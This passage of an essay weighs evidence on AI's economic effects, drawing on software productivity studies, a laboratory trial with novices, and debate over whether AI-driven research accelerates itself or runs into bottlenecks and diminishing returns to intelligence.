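So programmers made 180 per cent more commits but released only 30 per cent more software. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work at each stage, such as checking code and deciding what to release. In their model, if one stage supplies $A$ times as much work and people's effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output rises by a factor of

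$$\left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here $\theta$ is how strongly the next stage depends on the work it receives, and $\sigma$ is how easily that work can replace human effort. If $\sigma$ were zero, the next stage would need work and effort in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs frames and wheels. Demirer and colleagues estimate $\sigma$ at 0.25, which makes $\rho$ equal to −3. If $\theta$ is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, doubling the supply of code raises the next stage's output by 21 per cent, and an unlimited supply raises it by 26 per cent.

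That limit is stricter than Amdahl's law suggests, because the formula behind it assumes programmers can't use the hours they save to do more checking. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that people do adjust in practice. They also show that a tool has a larger effect if it works closer to the final stage, since its gains then pass through fewer bottlenecks.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app stores. The number of new apps had risen, most sharply in Apple's store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may not be very good, or users may need longer to find them, and the data can't show which. The programmers also chose to adopt the tools, so some of the measured gain may come from other things happening in their work, though the researchers found no sign that adopters were already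 pulling ahead.

The study therefore shows that the stages people carry out limit the value of easily produced code, but it doesn't show that intelligence has little value at those stages. A system that could reliably decide which app was worth building would be working on one of these limiting stages.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows the same process inside one software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

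Some of that rise would have happened anyway. To estimate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer before and after adopting it, and allowed for changes that affected everybody in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI made developers 46 per cent more productive by this measure. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with developers who hadn't yet adopted AI, gave average gains of roughly 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically reliable. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows with use, but its true size remains uncertain.

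The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers didn't reach the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. Code reviewers became the bottleneck. Each had twice as many pull requests to deal with, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent as AI programs took over much of the checking. The company didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, which is mildly reassuring, but problems such as code that is hard to maintain may take years to appear.

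Surroundings made a large difference here too. AI adoption raised output by 44 per cent in code the company had started since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older code, where the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. The company also paid for unlimited use of the tools and encouraged people to experiment, so most firms would probably gain less.

### Novices in a laboratory

Software is easy for a language model to work with because it consists of text. In a study run in the summer of 2025 and published in February 2026, the research group Active Site tested AI in hands-on work. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone, and gave them several weeks to complete a series of biology tasks.

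Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core series of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6.

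Of the three studies of people at work, this trial makes the cleanest comparison because it assigned people at random. It is good evidence that the chat models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent experimenters, as one would expect if laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. But so few people in either group finished that even twice as many successes with AI would not have been statistically significant. The trial also tested only novices getting advice, so we can't tell from it what a skilled biologist or a laboratory robot would do with the same model. The models it tested are also now more than a year old.

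### Whether AI research feeds on itself

AI companies are a special workplace because their product may help to make its own successor. Economists who study growth often write the growth rate of a technology as

$$g = c\,E^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

where $A$ is the current level of the technology, $E$ is research effort and $c$ is a constant. A larger $\beta$ means that ideas become harder to find more quickly. $\lambda$ is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and compete for equipment. If AI did all the research, and effort rose in proportion to its ability, the growth rate would be proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. With $\lambda$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 0.5, each doubling of ability would raise the growth rate by 41 per cent. If the two values were reversed, each doubling would cut it by 29 per cent. So diminishing returns are compatible with acceleration, as long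 as $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If his measure works like Yudkowsky's $k$, the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement leads to, then $k$ is now between 0.1 and 0.2. All the later rounds together would then add only 11 to 25 per cent to the original gain.

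*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a November post on Noahpinion, summarises the more recent debate. Naam's reasons for scepticism include OpenAI data showing that AI can automate only short pieces of research, and the lack of visible acceleration. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, since each unit of progress has required more resources than the last. Dwarkesh Patel disagrees because he thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from poor to excellent very quickly. The comparison is weakest on how ideas are checked, because some ideas about training can be confirmed only in a large, expensive training run.

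The newest evidence favours those who expect faster progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's progress had sped up in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Noah Smith cautions that METR relied on Anthropic's own index of ability and on data that outsiders can't see. Woodhouse, in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that it could be progressing twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025.

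Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its systems completed 26 per cent of its AI research and development with only general supervision, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report. By Amdahl's law, if that work had once taken 26 per cent of the time and now took none, and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, the remaining work would also have to go about one and a half times as fast, through AI assistance, more staff or more computers.

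InfoCom covers a paper by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They think full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand people who now develop the leading models. They also say that limited hardware, the difficulty of automating everything, and diminishing returns could slow progress. For example, if a thousand times as many researchers shared the same chips, each could run only a thousandth as many experiments.

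The METR report has led some forecasters to expect faster progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi describes several of these revised forecasts, including one by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who now expects very rapid progress very soon. In thezvi's view, many of these forecasters are reacting late to things the companies had already said. The forecasts rest largely on the same few measurements, so they add little independent evidence.

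Even a strong self-improvement loop might produce systems that are better at AI research without producing a general superintelligence. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) makes this case in a modern version of Chollet's argument. Reed thinks a system gets good at solving problems only by meeting them, and that a data centre supplies few of the problems that arise in, say, running a hospital. The system would have to work in hospitals, which takes time. Developers could speed this up by running copies in many hospitals at once and training the next model on what they all learned, but even a thousand copies can't find out in a week whether a patient is well a year after an operation.

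### Slow adoption or low returns

In July 2026 Noah Smith asked on Noahpinion why ordinary life had changed so little, even though he thought machines were already smarter than people in many ways. AI had begun to solve well-known open problems in mathematics, but employment had not been greatly disrupted and productivity growth was good rather than extraordinary. He set out two kinds of explanation. The writer Ruxandra Teslo blames bottlenecks such as poor governance, while others, including Chollet, suspect that intelligence itself has diminishing returns.

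Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes, gives a reason for the second view. He argues that people know a limited number of facts about the world, and reasoning only fills the gaps between them. This works well in mathematics and programming, but in complex systems such as economies the facts are too sparse, and thinking harder "doesn't produce new facts". ARC-AGI-3 is a small example of reasoning still helping when facts are missing. Astra had to collect its facts by acting, and it needed about half as many actions as the median person. A better reasoner can choose which facts to look for, but it is unclear how much that helps in an economy, where each experiment may take years and nobody can repeat it exactly.

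Smith takes the possibility of diminishing returns seriously but still expects large gains, partly because companies can build more data centres and run more copies of a model. Human intelligence can't expand like that, since the number of people depends on birth rates.

Arithmetic explains part of the puzzle without either theory. If AI doubles the speed of tasks that take up 5 per cent of working time, total output rises by about 2.6 per cent. Spread over three years, that is less than 1 per cent a year, which economists could easily miss amid normal yearly variation in growth. AI can therefore have a very large effect on some jobs and only a modest effect on the whole economy.

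Earlier inventions also took a long time to pay off. In 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they didn't supply more than half until about 1920. According to the economic historian Paul David, many factories at first just replaced their steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work. Anyone who judged electricity by the productivity figures for 1900 would have badly underestimated it. But many inventions that start slowly never amount to much, so the comparison can't show that AI will repeat electricity's success.

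Slow adoption and low returns lead to different predictions, at least in principle:

| What one could observe | If adoption is slow | If returns to intelligence are low |
|---|---|---|
| Gains of people who keep using the same model | Keep rising for a long time | Soon level off |
| New firms that organise their work around AI | Move far ahead of old firms | Stay close to old firms |
| A much better model in a firm that has already adapted | Brings a large gain | Brings a small gain |

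At the company that He and colleagues studied, the gain rose from about 1.5 times after three months of use to about 2 times after nine, by a less strict method than their main estimate. That rise fits slow adoption, but new models came out during the same months, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of practice from that of better models. The larger gains in newer code also fit slow adoption, although the newer code used more modern programming languages, which may be easier for AI. The app-store figures fit both columns, because three months may be too short for people to find a good app, and because many of the new apps may not be worth using.

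A third explanation is that the models may still be weak at the tasks that limit overall output, which is easy to overlook because their test scores are so high. People check the code, choose the products and handle the test tubes partly because they don't trust current systems to do these things well. If a future model could do them well, output might rise sharply in a firm where better models had previously made little difference. In that case, a small gain from today's AI would reflect its weakest abilities, and we could learn very little from it about what a system that exceeded people in nearly everything could do.
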